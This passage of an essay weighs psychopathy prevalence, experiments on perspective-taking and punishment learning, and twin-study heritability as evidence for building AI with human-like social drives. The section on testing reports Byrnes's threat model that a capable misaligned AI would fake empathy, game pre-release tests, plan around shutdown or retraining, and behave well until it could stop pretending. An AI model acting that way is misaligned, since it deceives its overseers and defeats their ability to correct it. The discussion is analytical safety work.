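Most of the other instruments are self-report questionnaires, and some of the cut-offs are arbitrary. Two studies of students counted anyone who scored 3 or more on at least half of 16 items as psychopathic. Four others used a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and counted people above 65 or 70. If scores follow a bell curve, 2.3 per cent of the reference population will score above 70 and 6.7 per cent above 65, however common psychopathic traits are in that population. One of the PCL-R studies, on the other hand, had already excluded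 men with antisocial personality disorder, which probably lowered its figure.

When Sanz-García and colleagues considered the instrument and the type of sample together, only the type of sample remained a significant predictor of prevalence, though the instrument came close to significance. The striking figure for organisations comes from three studies with 668 people in all. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions of psychopathy to the same 682 people and found low rates with all of them.

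Most of the evidence also suggests that psychopathy is the far end of traits that everybody has to some extent. The rate then depends on where researchers draw the line, much as the share of tall people depends on what counts as tall. These surveys therefore can't provide a natural failure rate for human values, because a designer would first have to decide how little concern for people counts as a failure.

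### Two experiments on what psychopaths do differently

Psychopaths can be skilled manipulators, which takes some grasp of what other people think. To find out why people with this skill do so much harm, Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers of Yale tested 106 men in a high-security prison. *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* (Neuroscience News, 2018) describes the experiment. Each man saw a picture of some dots and an avatar dressed as an inmate, who could see either all of the dots or only some. He then judged, as fast as he could, whether a given number matched the number of dots he saw or, on other trials, the number the avatar saw.

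Most people answer more slowly when the avatar's view differs from their own, even if they are asked only about their own. For example, a man who sees two dots usually takes longer to say so if the avatar sees only one. Psychologists call this altercentric interference, and Drayton's team took it as a sign that people keep track of each other's viewpoints without meaning to. In egocentric interference, a person's own view slows their judgement about the avatar's.

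Men with high psychopathy scores showed as much egocentric interference as the others but less altercentric interference. They took the avatar's view accurately when the task required it. The men with the weakest altercentric interference also had more assault charges. The researchers concluded that psychopaths can consider another person's perspective when they have a reason to, but are less inclined to do it automatically. *Thinking about Others' Minds* describes a similar pattern in children with both conduct problems and callousness. These children have the basic ability to work out what others think, but their behaviour suggests that they use it less readily.

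However, the interference may have little to do with other minds. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018), in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, used a different task and found as much interference in non-social conditions as in social ones. Santos was also an author of the prison study. If the same holds for the dot task, the psychopathic prisoners may just have been harder to distract. Against this, *Does interference between self and other perspectives in theory of mind tasks reflect a common underlying process?* reports that altercentric interference in the dot task was unrelated to performance on tests of general self-control. A related automatic habit, looking where somebody else is looking, showed no link with psychopathic traits in 65 men outside prison. The idea that psychopaths lack automatic perspective-taking is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited.

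The other experiment, *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy* (Blair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2004), tested learning from punishment. It compared 19 people classed as psychopathic on the PCL-R with 21 who were not. Eight numbers came up on a screen one at a time, and each person chose whether to press a key. Pressing for four of the numbers won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Each number appeared ten times, so people could learn by trial and error when not to press.

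Both groups learned to press for the winning numbers, and both missed fewer chances when the prize was larger. The psychopathic group pressed for the losing numbers more often than the comparison group did, and they made as many mistakes with large losses as with small ones. The comparison group made fewer mistakes as the losses grew.

An older experiment suggests that the problem is narrower than an inability to learn from punishment. In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, Newman and Kosson (1986) gave 60 prisoners a similar task for money. The psychopaths made more errors than the other prisoners when they could both win and lose, but did as well when the only goal was to avoid punishment. Byrnes has offered a more mundane explanation for the 2004 result, which is that some participants may have cared less about points than about the fun of pressing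 the key to see what happened.

### Knowing what people feel and caring about it

Byrnes needs this research to show only that people can be clever and socially capable with little concern for others, and the evidence supports that fairly well. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, includes a study of 110 people by Lockwood and colleagues, in which those with more psychopathic traits shared others' emotions less but were no worse at working out what others were thinking. People with more autistic traits showed the reverse pattern. The two abilities can therefore vary separately, which would be surprising if understanding people automatically produced concern for them. Psychopaths also have no obvious general deficit in planning and self-control. Their behaviour suggests one, but studies had given mixed results before Rodriguez et al. (2025) studied the question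 in 811 incarcerated men.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, distinguishes understanding people from caring about them, and points out that hunters and soldiers think hard about the minds of those they are about to kill. He gives the example of a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. A person with no social drives can learn from watching Ahmed that he wants ice cream, that people who queue get some, and that nobody minds. These facts give the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already likes ice cream. Most people would also feel a slight pull to do as Ahmed does, especially if they admire him. Byrnes thinks this pull comes from inborn drives and that no amount of observation would create it.

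This distinction exposes a weakness in one proposal for preventing psychopathic AI, which draws on the two experiments above. It would force an AI to predict how each of its actions would affect other people, and make sure that the AI learns from punishment as well as reward. Compulsory prediction would stop an AI from harming people through inattention, but a torturer also needs accurate predictions of what will hurt. The proposal does call for feeding the predictions into the AI's decisions, but that leaves the original problem of making the AI treat a person's distress as bad.

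Psychopaths show that a brain can be intelligent without much concern for others, but not that concern has to come from special circuitry, since it might grow out of dealing with others under the right conditions. A critic of Byrnes made this argument about AI, saying that a system trained among many other agents might well learn kindness because kindness benefits it. Byrnes replied with the example of a craft brewer, who works with yeast every day and learns to supply what it needs, to the benefit of both, but doesn't love the yeast. Similarly, an AI that cooperates because cooperation is useful may stop when it no longer is.

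He therefore expects a powerful brain-like AI to be ruthless unless someone works out how to prevent it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that systems built to find whatever plan best achieves a goal will lie and cheat when that works. He exempts today's language models because they mostly imitate people. He says evolution made humans less ruthless by giving them social instincts, and programmers would have to do something comparable for AI.

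The same facts give Byrnes some reason for hope. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of humans have inborn drives that make them value empathy, norm-following and ordinary social relationships for their own sake. He cites no survey for the figure, and none of the surveys above measured drives, but it is roughly consistent with psychopathy affecting between 1 and 5 per cent of people. If these drives produce some concern for others in nearly everyone, across very different childhoods, they are much more reliable than anything AI designers now know how to write.

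### How bad is a one per cent failure rate?

A critic can accept all of this and still object that a failure rate of one in a hundred is too high. Airlines would ground an aircraft that crashed that often, and a powerful AI without concern for people could do far more damage than a plane crash.

The size of the risk depends on how many systems there are and whether they fail separately. Suppose that training produces an AI without concern for people 1 per cent of the time. If developers train 100 systems and each succeeds or fails independently, the probability of at least one failure is

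1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With a failure rate of 4.5 per cent for each system, the general-population estimate, the probability would be 99 per cent. Developers would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2,000 for each system to bring that probability below 5 per cent.

But software can be copied. If developers train one system and run it 100 times, there is a 99 per cent chance that every copy cares about people and a 1 per cent chance that none does. The expected number of bad systems is one, the same as if they had trained 100 systems independently. Independent training will probably produce at least one bad system, but most of the others will be good and might help to contain it. Copying will probably produce no bad systems, but if the original is bad, there will be no good copies to contain the others. Copying is better if a single bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, and independent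 training is better if the good majority can reliably stop a few bad ones. Human societies rely on the majority to contain psychopaths, which usually works but has sometimes failed badly when one took power.

Developers can also test an AI before releasing it, which parents cannot do with a child. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of the failures and never rejects a good system. Among systems that pass, the share of failures is

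(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 per cent. With this lower rate, 100 independently trained systems would include at least one failure with a probability of just under 10 per cent. Occasional false alarms would mainly cost money, since developers could discard a good system and train another.

The same test is nearly useless if the training process is bad. Suppose that 99 per cent of systems turn out badly, which is closer to what Byrnes expects when nobody has built in social drives, and that developers keep training new ones until one passes. The system that passes still has a 91 per cent chance of being a bad one. Testing can make a process as reliable as human development considerably safer, but it can't substitute for such a process.

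The calculation also assumes that failed AIs don't try to pass the test. Some people already fake empathy, and Byrnes cites a passage in Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test* that describes one man's chats about empathy as training in how to fake it. Byrnes expects a capable AI with bad goals to foresee that its programmers would shut it down or retrain it if they noticed, and to plan around that. It might behave perfectly until it had enough resources to stop pretending. If half of all failures could always fool the test, and the test caught 90 per cent of the rest, the failure rate would be about 0.55 per cent instead of 0.1. If all of them could, the rate would still be 1 per cent. The remaining failures would also be the most dangerous, because they would be the best at planning and deception.

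The laboratory tests for psychopathy also don't transfer easily to AI. The dot task works on prisoners because most people don't know what their reaction times reveal and can't adjust them by a few hundredths of a second. A computer can delay its answer by any amount. Developers could instead place an AI in an invented situation where betrayal seems to benefit it, but they would have to be sure that the AI believed the situation was real. Inspecting a system's internal workings might avoid this problem, if researchers knew what concern for people looked like there.

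### Whether the cause is in the drives or in the learning

A designer could remove some causes of psychopathy more easily than others. If psychopaths have weak or missing social drives, the remedy is to give the AI strong ones. Programmers write the reward function, and Byrnes considers the choice of that function by far the most important point of intervention (*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, 2026). If psychopaths instead have normal drives that never became attached to their targets, because of bad luck or a bad childhood, the designer would have to control a long learning process and check the result.

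Psychologists have argued about a similar question for decades. Rothemund et al. (2012) set out the two main theories. Blair holds that psychopaths react weakly to emotionally important things, partly because of unusual activity in the amygdala, but can reason about them normally. Joseph Newman proposes that the weak emotional response may result from how they control attention, so that a psychopath focused on a goal doesn't take in a frightened face.

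Some physiological evidence favours Blair. *Autonomic responsivity during passive avoidance in incarcerated psychopaths* reports that psychopaths had lower heart rates after punishment, although the researchers had predicted higher ones. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* reviews work in which people looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful situations. Callous people had a weaker brain response than others only when the researchers told them to focus on how concerned they felt. Newman's theory fits his own finding that psychopaths avoid punishment well when that is their only goal. It also fits an experiment described in *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, in which psychopaths watched videos of hand movements. Brain areas involved in empathy were less active in psychopaths than in other people, but the difference shrank when the researchers told them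 to empathise.

Both theories may be right about different traits. *Brainwaves reveal two different biological roots for psychopathic behavior* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in the general population that linked boldness to changes in attention and meanness to a blunted reaction to distressing pictures. If so, meanness matters more for alignment, because indifference to suffering is the defect that designers want to avoid, while boldness can be useful, for example in a firefighter.

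Some results don't fit the simple idea that psychopathy dulls emotional responses. In an experiment described by PsyPost, jailed men with stronger psychopathic traits reported feeling sad when they recalled a time they had felt very sad. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* found that psychopathy scores among women in prison did not predict how strongly their brains responded overall to pictures of pain, but did predict how certain regions worked together.

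Twin studies suggest that much of the cause is present early. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings of seven-year-old British twins to estimate that genes account for about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest. This is evidence against bad parenting as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the difference comes from drives or from learning, since genes build the learning system too.

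Byrnes attributes psychopathy mainly to differences in people's drives. He dislikes calling it a deficit, because nothing need be broken. Everyone may have the same drives, with a few unusually strong or weak in some people. Some psychopaths, for example, may have a strong wish to dominate. Thinking about others' feelings tends to feel good, so most people do it often enough that it becomes a habit. A child who doesn't find it rewarding would never form the habit, and as an adult might show exactly what Drayton's team found. So what looks like a failure of perspective-taking could begin as a difference in what feels rewarding. Byrnes predicts that a child with these drives would grow up to be a psychopath even if surrounded by kindness and encouragement.

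Byrnes also suspects that many such people are chronically under-aroused, so they barely feel guilt or fear and look for excitement. He cites Adrian Raine, who considers a low resting heart rate the best physiological predictor of which young people will become violent criminals. He also mentions a clinical psychologist who gave stimulants to severely callous children and saw their behaviour improve. Byrnes has low confidence in the theory, and the children may have behaved better without caring more about others. But if a general trait like low arousal can weaken compassion, a designer who copied only the compassion circuit might leave out something it needs.

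Even if Newman is right about attention, an AI designer might be able to fix the problem. If the inborn reflex that turned Anna's attention to Tom were weak, her compassion circuit could be intact but never have a target. A psychologist would call this a disorder of attention, but in an AI the designer would specify the reflex along with the compassion circuit.

The cause of psychopathy also affects the chance of a failure. The 1 per cent figure describes people who differ in their genes, whereas a hundred AIs with the same reward function would be more like identical siblings. If psychopathy comes mostly from the settings of the drives, nearly all of those AIs would turn out well or nearly all would turn out badly, and the chance of at least one failure could be far below 63 per cent. A designer could reuse settings that worked, but setting the drive behind compassion too low would produce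 a psychopath almost every time, and training more systems from the same design would offer little protection.

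## Twin and adoption studies: what makes people's values differ

A hundred AIs with the same reward function would resemble identical twins. For decades, psychologists have measured how alike identical twins turn out, to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Their results also give evidence about how much of the diversity in human values is due to chance. That part would remain even if a designer copied a kind person's drives and upbringing.

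### Heritability and the two kinds of environment

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait across a population that comes from genetic differences. In *Heritability: Five Battles*, Byrnes imagines a world in which everyone has the same DNA. Eye colour would vary much less and height somewhat less, but people would still speak as many different native languages. Heritability is therefore high for eye colour, medium for height and zero for native language.

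A trait can depend on genes and still have low heritability. Genes cause people to grow arms, but nearly everyone has two, and most people with fewer lost an arm in an accident. Conversely, divorce is heritable, because genes influence personality and looks, which affect how marriages go.

Researchers divide the remaining differences into two parts. The shared environment is whatever makes children in the same home more alike, such as their parents' income or style of discipline. The non-shared environment is whatever makes them differ despite sharing a home, such as an illness or a chance friendship. By convention, the non-shared part also includes measurement error.

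Twins make it possible to estimate all three shares. Identical twins have virtually the same genes, and fraternal twins have on average half of their variable genes in common. Let A be the share due to genes, C the share due to the shared environment and E the rest. Let rMZ be the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins on some trait, and rDZ the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic) twins. If genetic effects simply add up, and a common home makes both kinds of twin equally alike, then

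rMZ = A + C

rDZ = A/2 + C.

Solving these gives

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ.

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.50 on a questionnaire about kindness and fraternal twins at 0.25. Then A is 0.5, C is 0 and E is 0.5. If the correlations are instead 0.60 and 0.40, A is 0.4, C is 0.2 and E is 0.4. In this second case, the fraternal correlation is more than half the identical one, and the formulas attribute the excess to the home.

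Adoption studies estimate the shared environment more directly. Adoptive siblings grow up together but are not genetically related, so any resemblance between them beyond that of two strangers must come from the home or from how agencies match children to families.

### Kindness, values and politics

Studies of how much adults care about others often give figures close to the first example. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, a study of South Korean twins, summarises earlier research as showing that genes account for about half of the variance in altruism, empathy and social responsibility by adulthood. Ando and Kawamoto (2021), in *Genetic and Environmental Structure of Altruism Characterized by Recipients*, surveyed 461 pairs of adult Japanese twins about their altruism towards family, friends and strangers. They found a single factor behind all three, with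 genes explaining 51 per cent of the variance in that factor and the shared environment explaining none.

Genes seem to matter more for one component of empathy, sharing other people's emotions, than for another, understanding them. *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (2020) pooled twin studies and estimated a heritability of 48 per cent for sharing emotions and 27 per cent for understanding them. The shared environment accounted for a further 12 per cent of the variation in performance on tests of understanding. These estimates roughly fit the idea that sharing a feeling depends mostly on inborn drives and understanding it depends more on learning, though other explanations would fit too.

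The home matters more in small children. *The developmental origins of a disposition toward empathy* (2008) reports on 409 pairs of twins who were observed between 14 and 36 months old while their mother or an examiner pretended to be in pain. As the children got older, genetic effects on their responses grew and the effects of the shared environment shrank.

Heritability estimates depend heavily on how a trait is measured. According to the review *Parental and Genetic Contributions to Prosocial Behavior During Childhood*, genetic effects look stronger when parents fill in questionnaires than when researchers observe the children. Single decisions about money give lower figures still. In the trust game, one player chooses how much money to send to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player chooses how much to return. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms*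 reports that Cesarini and colleagues had twins play this game, and estimated the heritability of trust at 10 per cent in the American sample and 20 per cent in the Swedish one (confidence interval 3 to 38 per cent). One decision in a game is a noisy measure of character, and all of that noise is counted in E, which lowers the heritability estimate.

For values in a broader sense, such as security, achievement or concern for everyone's welfare, heritability estimates vary widely. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies and found significant heritabilities from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent, and generally weaker effects of the shared environment. Kandler (2016) studied 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents. Children's values resembled their parents' mainly because they shared genes, and most of the variation came from the non-shared environment.

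Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, describes research by Timothy Bates on Australian twins. Bates estimated a heritability of 58 per cent for impartial beneficence, the commitment to everyone's welfare without favouritism, and 42 per cent for willingness to harm some people for a greater good. The genetic influences on the two were largely separate. This is especially relevant to alignment because designers would presumably want an AI with plenty of the first attitude and very little of the second, and in humans, at least, having one does not seem to entail having the other.

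The shared environment seems to matter more for some religious and political traits. *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015), the largest survey of the field, covers 17,804 traits from 2,748 publications. Its results for religion and spirituality suggest a substantial effect of the shared environment. Byrnes cites similar findings for religious affiliation and identification with a political party, but not for how liberal or conservative people are overall. Someone from a Catholic family usually remains a Catholic, at least in name, and someone who picks a party early often never changes it. But people of many temperaments can belong to the same church or party, and they find the part of it that suits them.

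This fits the idea that drives are inborn and their targets are learned. People may come to want to belong to whichever church or party is nearby, while genes affect how strongly they want to belong. If so, upbringing influences a drive's target more than its strength.

Researchers have given particular attention to two political attitudes. Authoritarianism is a preference for order, convention and obedience, and social dominance orientation is a preference for a hierarchy of groups with one's own near the top. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, studied 708 complete pairs of Norwegian twins with an average age of 65. They also measured trust, altruism and feelings about close relationships, and their best model included an effect of shared environment only for authoritarianism. Social dominance is the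 more worrying attitude for a designer because it resembles the case of the man who loves his family and despises the people across the river.

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) used data from 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. The study also included parents and other siblings, so it could separate influences that a study of twins alone cannot. Parents influenced their children's authoritarianism through both genes and the home environment, but their non-genetic influence on social dominance orientation was negligible. Experiences shared only by the twins affected both attitudes.

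The table applies the formulas to some of the published correlations. The German figures come from an earlier study that Kandler and colleagues cite. That study corrected for measurement error by combining people's answers about themselves with answers from people who knew them.

| Trait and source | rMZ | rDZ | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits (Polderman and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
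| Temperament and personality (Polderman and colleagues) | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.53 |
| Social values (Polderman and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Authoritarianism, corrected for error (Kandler and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Social dominance, corrected for error (Kandler and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Trust game, United States (*Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms*) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
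| Trust game, Sweden (*Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms*) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.48 | −0.23 | 0.75 |

Social values are an exception to the general pattern, in that the home influences them more than genes do. This result is shaky, because many more studies reported a correlation for identical twins than for fraternal ones. Based on the standard errors, the 95 per cent interval for heritability is roughly −10 to 40 per cent. Bioscience Technology's *In-Depth Look at History's Largest Genetic Twin Study* (2015) gives a heritability of 30 per cent for the same category.

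### Doubts about the method

A negative share of variance is impossible, so the Swedish trust result must reflect either sampling error or a false assumption. Critics have questioned several of the formulas' assumptions.

The best known is the equal-environments assumption, that a shared upbringing adds no more to the similarity of identical twins than to that of fraternal twins. Parents might treat identical twins more similarly, such as by dressing them alike. If this adds v to the correlation between identical twins, the formulas give an A that is 2v too high and a C that is v too low. In the example with correlations of 0.50 and 0.25, a v of 0.05 would mean that the true A is 0.40 and the true C is 0.05.

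Byrnes notes that similar treatment doesn't always violate the assumption. For example, strong-willed children might provoke their parents into being strict, and that strictness might make the children anxious later. Identical twins would both be strong-willed more often than fraternal twins, so their parents would treat them more alike. But their genes would have caused that treatment, and heritability by definition includes such effects. Similar treatment violates the assumption only if parents treat twins alike because they believe the twins are identical. Some parents are wrong about whether their twins are identical, and studies of their children generally suggest that the assumption is reasonable. Eric Turkheimer, a behaviour geneticist whose book Byrnes discusses, sees the remaining doubt as a reason not to obsess over the second decimal place of heritability estimates.

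Couples tend to have similar politics, which causes an error in the other direction. Kandler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. Fraternal twins born to such couples will share more than half of the relevant genetic variants, and the formulas will wrongly count the extra resemblance as an effect of the home. This probably inflates the figures for C in the German rows of the table. The earlier study's estimates of the shared environment fell when it took account of partners' similarity, and what remained came mostly from influences within the twins' own generation, such as friends.

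A more complicated dispute concerns genes whose effects depend on other genes. Byrnes gives the example of sports injuries, which might require both a taste for thrills and weak bones. Fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, but only about a quarter of the pairs of such genes, so they resemble each other much less than identical twins do on a trait that depends on combinations. If D is the share of variance due to combinations of two genes, the formulas overstate A by 1.5D and understate C by D/2.

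This error can hide a real effect of the home. Suppose the true shares are 0.20 for additive genetic effects, 0.30 for combinations of gene variants, 0.15 for the shared environment and 0.35 for the rest. Identical twins will correlate at 0.65 and fraternal twins at 0.325, half as much. The formulas will give a heritability of 0.65 and no effect of the shared environment. Polderman and colleagues found that 69 per cent of traits fit this two-to-one ratio, and argued that most genetic effects are additive and that the shared environment has little influence. They acknowledged that a good fit doesn't prove the simple model.

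Byrnes accepts additive genetic effects for traits such as height but thinks combinations of genes are important for personality, mental health and behaviour. He cites research on neuroticism in which ordinary siblings correlated at 0.07 to 0.14 and identical twins at 0.42 to 0.49. A 2015 meta-analysis, *Heritability of personality*, also supports his view, with an average heritability of 0.47 in twin studies and 0.22 in family and adoption studies. But identical twins would also look unusually similar if the equal-environments assumption were false, so this gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

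Studies of DNA give even lower figures. Researchers add up the small effects of many genetic variants to get a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from a person's genome. According to Turkheimer, such scores explain about 40 per cent of the variance in height but less than 5 per cent for personality or depression. Part of what they explain may be due to the family. A score for years of education explained 13 per cent of the variance among unrelated people but only 3 per cent after researchers controlled for the parents' DNA.

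Turkheimer infers that genes explain much less of human behaviour than people once thought. Byrnes replies that a score that adds up the separate effects of genes will miss the effects of their combinations, however large the sample. Byrnes's argument seems stronger, because flaws in twin studies would have to be enormous to turn a true figure of 5 per cent into an estimate of 50. His explanation is still hard to test, since a trait might depend on a million combinations that each have a tiny effect.

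Most of these disputes don't affect the estimate of E, which depends only on the correlation between identical twins. It stays the same however researchers divide the rest of the variation between genes and home.

### Miller's critique of shard theory

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used findings from behaviour genetics to argue that shard theory is too close to a blank slate, by which he meant the view that newborns have little more than a few simple likes and dislikes and learn everything else from family and culture. He noted that no serious blank-slate theorist thinks the slate is completely blank. Even the strictest behaviourists agreed that sugar is rewarding from birth.

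Miller read shard theory as claiming that everyone starts with roughly the same crude reward circuits. If so, differences in adult values should come from differences in experience, but in twin studies, genes account for a good part of them. On his reading, the theory also predicts that genes have less influence as experience accumulates after birth. Miller objected that heritability often rises with age, and that for intelligence it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. He also cited brain scans showing genetic influences throughout the cortex, which shard theorists say starts out mostly random at a local level.

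He rejected Turner's argument that genes can't locate learned concepts in the brain. He thought the same reasoning would imply that evolution couldn't have produced a spine or a retina, since genes don't receive information about how a finished organ works.

Pope replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values, and doesn't predict any particular level of heritability. His rough guess was that genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait, including values. He also said that Miller had misread the argument about concepts, since a learned concept, unlike a spine, doesn't form in the same place in everybody.

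Turner saw no reason why reward circuits couldn't differ between the sexes or change with age. The brain scans didn't trouble him either. For example, genes might influence which parts of the cortex get the insulation that speeds up nerve signals, without containing instructions for recognising a dog.

Byrnes made a similar point about likes and dislikes. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and thousands of other things, but he doesn't have a gene for each. He probably does have genes that affect his senses of taste and beauty, and these make him more likely to enjoy some things than others. He guessed that a description of the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while a full list of an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

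He also suggested that heritability might rise with age because people need time to find the ideas their genes incline them to like. For example, a girl might have inborn drives that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but never hear any during a sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to come across those ideas.

Other participants suggested more ways genes could influence values. One pointed out that learning systems have many adjustable settings, such as the strength of curiosity and the pace of learning at different ages, and that small inherited differences in these could have large effects later. Another noted that experiences are heritable too. A sociable child makes more friends, so if friendship shapes values, genes for sociability shape them indirectly.

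These replies answer most of Miller's case. One would expect a heritability of 50 per cent if people inherit drives of different strengths and then learn from experience. But if shard theory is compatible with almost any heritability, high or low figures can't support it either. Miller's evidence still counts against a version in which everyone has the same reward circuits, and it implies that the strength of those circuits matters more than some of the early essays suggested.

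The evidence that genes matter more with age is also less general than he implied. Polderman and colleagues found that, across all traits, estimates of both heritability and the shared environment fell after adolescence. Kandler and colleagues predicted that genetic influence on the two political attitudes they studied would grow between ages 15 and 27, but it didn't change significantly.

Miller also complained that shard theorists begin by asking what genes can wire up, whereas evolutionary psychologists begin by asking what problem a behaviour evolved to solve. The replies didn't resolve this complaint. Someone who starts from the evolutionary psychologists' question will probably expect more specialised drives, and so a longer list of things for a designer to copy.

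### What a designer would control

The three shares correspond only loosely to the choices an AI designer makes. Genes are the closest match, because the inherited strength of a drive is something a designer would set in the reward function. The designer would also choose the pace of learning and the strength of curiosity. If genes account for half of the differences in altruism among people, a designer could probably choose some of the settings that matter.

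But genes also work through other people's reactions. Turkheimer borrows an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that starves and bullies children with red hair. Genes for red hair would lower test scores there, and a twin study would correctly count this as heritability, although the genes don't affect the brain directly. Some of the heritability of kindness could arise the same way. For example, people may treat attractive children more warmly, and those children may become warmer themselves. Copying a kind person's drives into an AI wouldn't reproduce that effect.

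If Byrnes is right that combinations of genes matter for personality, a designer can't adjust drives one at a time. Doubling the strength of compassion might make a calm agent kinder but a fearful one too distressed to help anybody. Copying only some of the human drives might also bring less benefit than expected. Fraternal twins share half of their variable genes, but in traits that depend on combinations of genes, they are much less than half as similar as identical twins. An AI with half the relevant drives might likewise get much less than half the benefit of having them all.

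Twin studies also miss whatever everyone has in common. If all humans had an equally strong drive to care for others, its heritability would be zero, like that of having two arms, but it might still be the main reason people are kind. The figures bear on why some people care more than others, but they can't show which drives an AI needs to care about people at all.

The shared environment is the closest match to upbringing, and its small share suggests that upbringing within the normal range has little lasting effect on how much people care. Parents who differ in warmth, strictness or choice of school generally don't raise children who differ much in personality as adults. Byrnes emphasises that this holds only for fairly common, middle-class ways of raising children, and not for severe deprivation. Twin studies also compare people within a single country, so their estimates of the home's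 effect leave out differences between cultures.

The non-shared part matters most for reliability because it sets a limit on how much variation would remain uncontrolled. Suppose that identical twins correlate at 0.5 on concern for others. If a designer could produce thousands of people with the same genes and home, the variance in their scores would be half that of the whole population. The standard deviation would be √0.5, or about 71 per cent, of the population's, so most of the usual spread would remain.

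However, part of that spread exists only in the scores. People answer the same question differently on different days, and a short questionnaire misses much of what it tries to measure. The altruism scale in Kleppesto and colleagues had five items, with an internal consistency of just 0.42. If that figure were the scale's true reliability, two people with exactly the same altruism would have scores that correlated at only 0.42. (It probably understates the reliability, since giving blood and giving money to a stranger are such different acts.)

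Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability corrects for this. With a correlation of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.625, so at most 37.5 per cent of the real differences are due to something other than genes and home. This improves the earlier estimate for a copy of the best of a thousand people, chosen with an imperfect test. The copy's expected advantage was 0.81 standard deviations if chance accounted for half the variance. If chance accounts for 37.5 per cent, the advantage is about 1.01, and the share of people who care more than the copy falls from 21 to 16 per cent. For authoritarianism, where the corrected correlation was 0.88, very little of the variance would remain uncontrolled.

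Even the corrected figure includes more than chance, such as friendships, teachers and illnesses that only one twin had. A designer could in principle give every AI the same experiences, but nobody knows how much this would help. Turkheimer calls the situation a "gloomy prospect" because the differences that researchers can measure between siblings' experiences, such as how their parents and teachers treat them, have no detectable effect on how they turn out. The rest may be luck or random events in the growing brain. Morris (2025), in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*, criticises Turkheimer for treating this unexplained part as a measure of free will, and points out that it is what is left after subtracting the effects of genes and shared environment. For the same reason, it isn't a measure of randomness either.

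Unlike parents, developers can also save the initial connections in the learning subsystem and start every system from the same ones. If the randomness comes from those connections, this would make the systems more alike without making them better.

### Why variance shares can't predict a new intervention

It is tempting to conclude from a small C that a designer shouldn't expect much from the training environment. But a share of variance depends on how many people receive an influence as well as on how strong it is. Suppose that some method of raising children increases their concern for others by d standard deviations, and that a fraction p of families use it, regardless of their genes. It adds

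p(1 − p)d²

to the variance, which was 1 without it. If the method raises concern by two standard deviations and one family in a hundred uses it, it adds about 0.04, or 4 per cent of the total. If half of families use it, it adds 1, which is half of the new total. If every family uses it, it adds nothing, because it no longer makes anyone different from anyone else. The effect on each child is the same throughout.

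Byrnes illustrates this with David Burns, a therapist who says he can usually cure stubborn depression in one long session. Byrnes finds it plausible that a child adopted by Burns would learn unusual control over their emotions and keep it for life. Twin and adoption studies offer almost no evidence either way, since hardly any parents have Burns's skill. They offer equally little evidence about the effects of new technologies and parenting styles, which were absent from the families researchers studied.

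Training an AI would be further from ordinary parenting than anything Burns does. In Byrnes's view, parents are characters in a child's training environment and don't train the child the way engineers train an AI. Children decide whom to admire, and often copy slightly older children rather than their parents. A developer chooses the AI's drives and the company it keeps, and may also be able to inspect some of its thinking. If parents had those powers, they would probably have much more influence, for better or worse.

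## Sharing, honesty and moral concern across cultures

Twin studies don't show how well concern for others holds up across cultures. Economists and anthropologists have tested this more directly by giving people around the world the chance to share money or keep it. Their experiments are the best check on the claim that most people come to care about others. Prosociality means caring about other people's welfare or making some sacrifice to benefit them. Each study measures a different prosocial act, and the results depend heavily on which act is measured.

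### Dividing money in fifteen small societies

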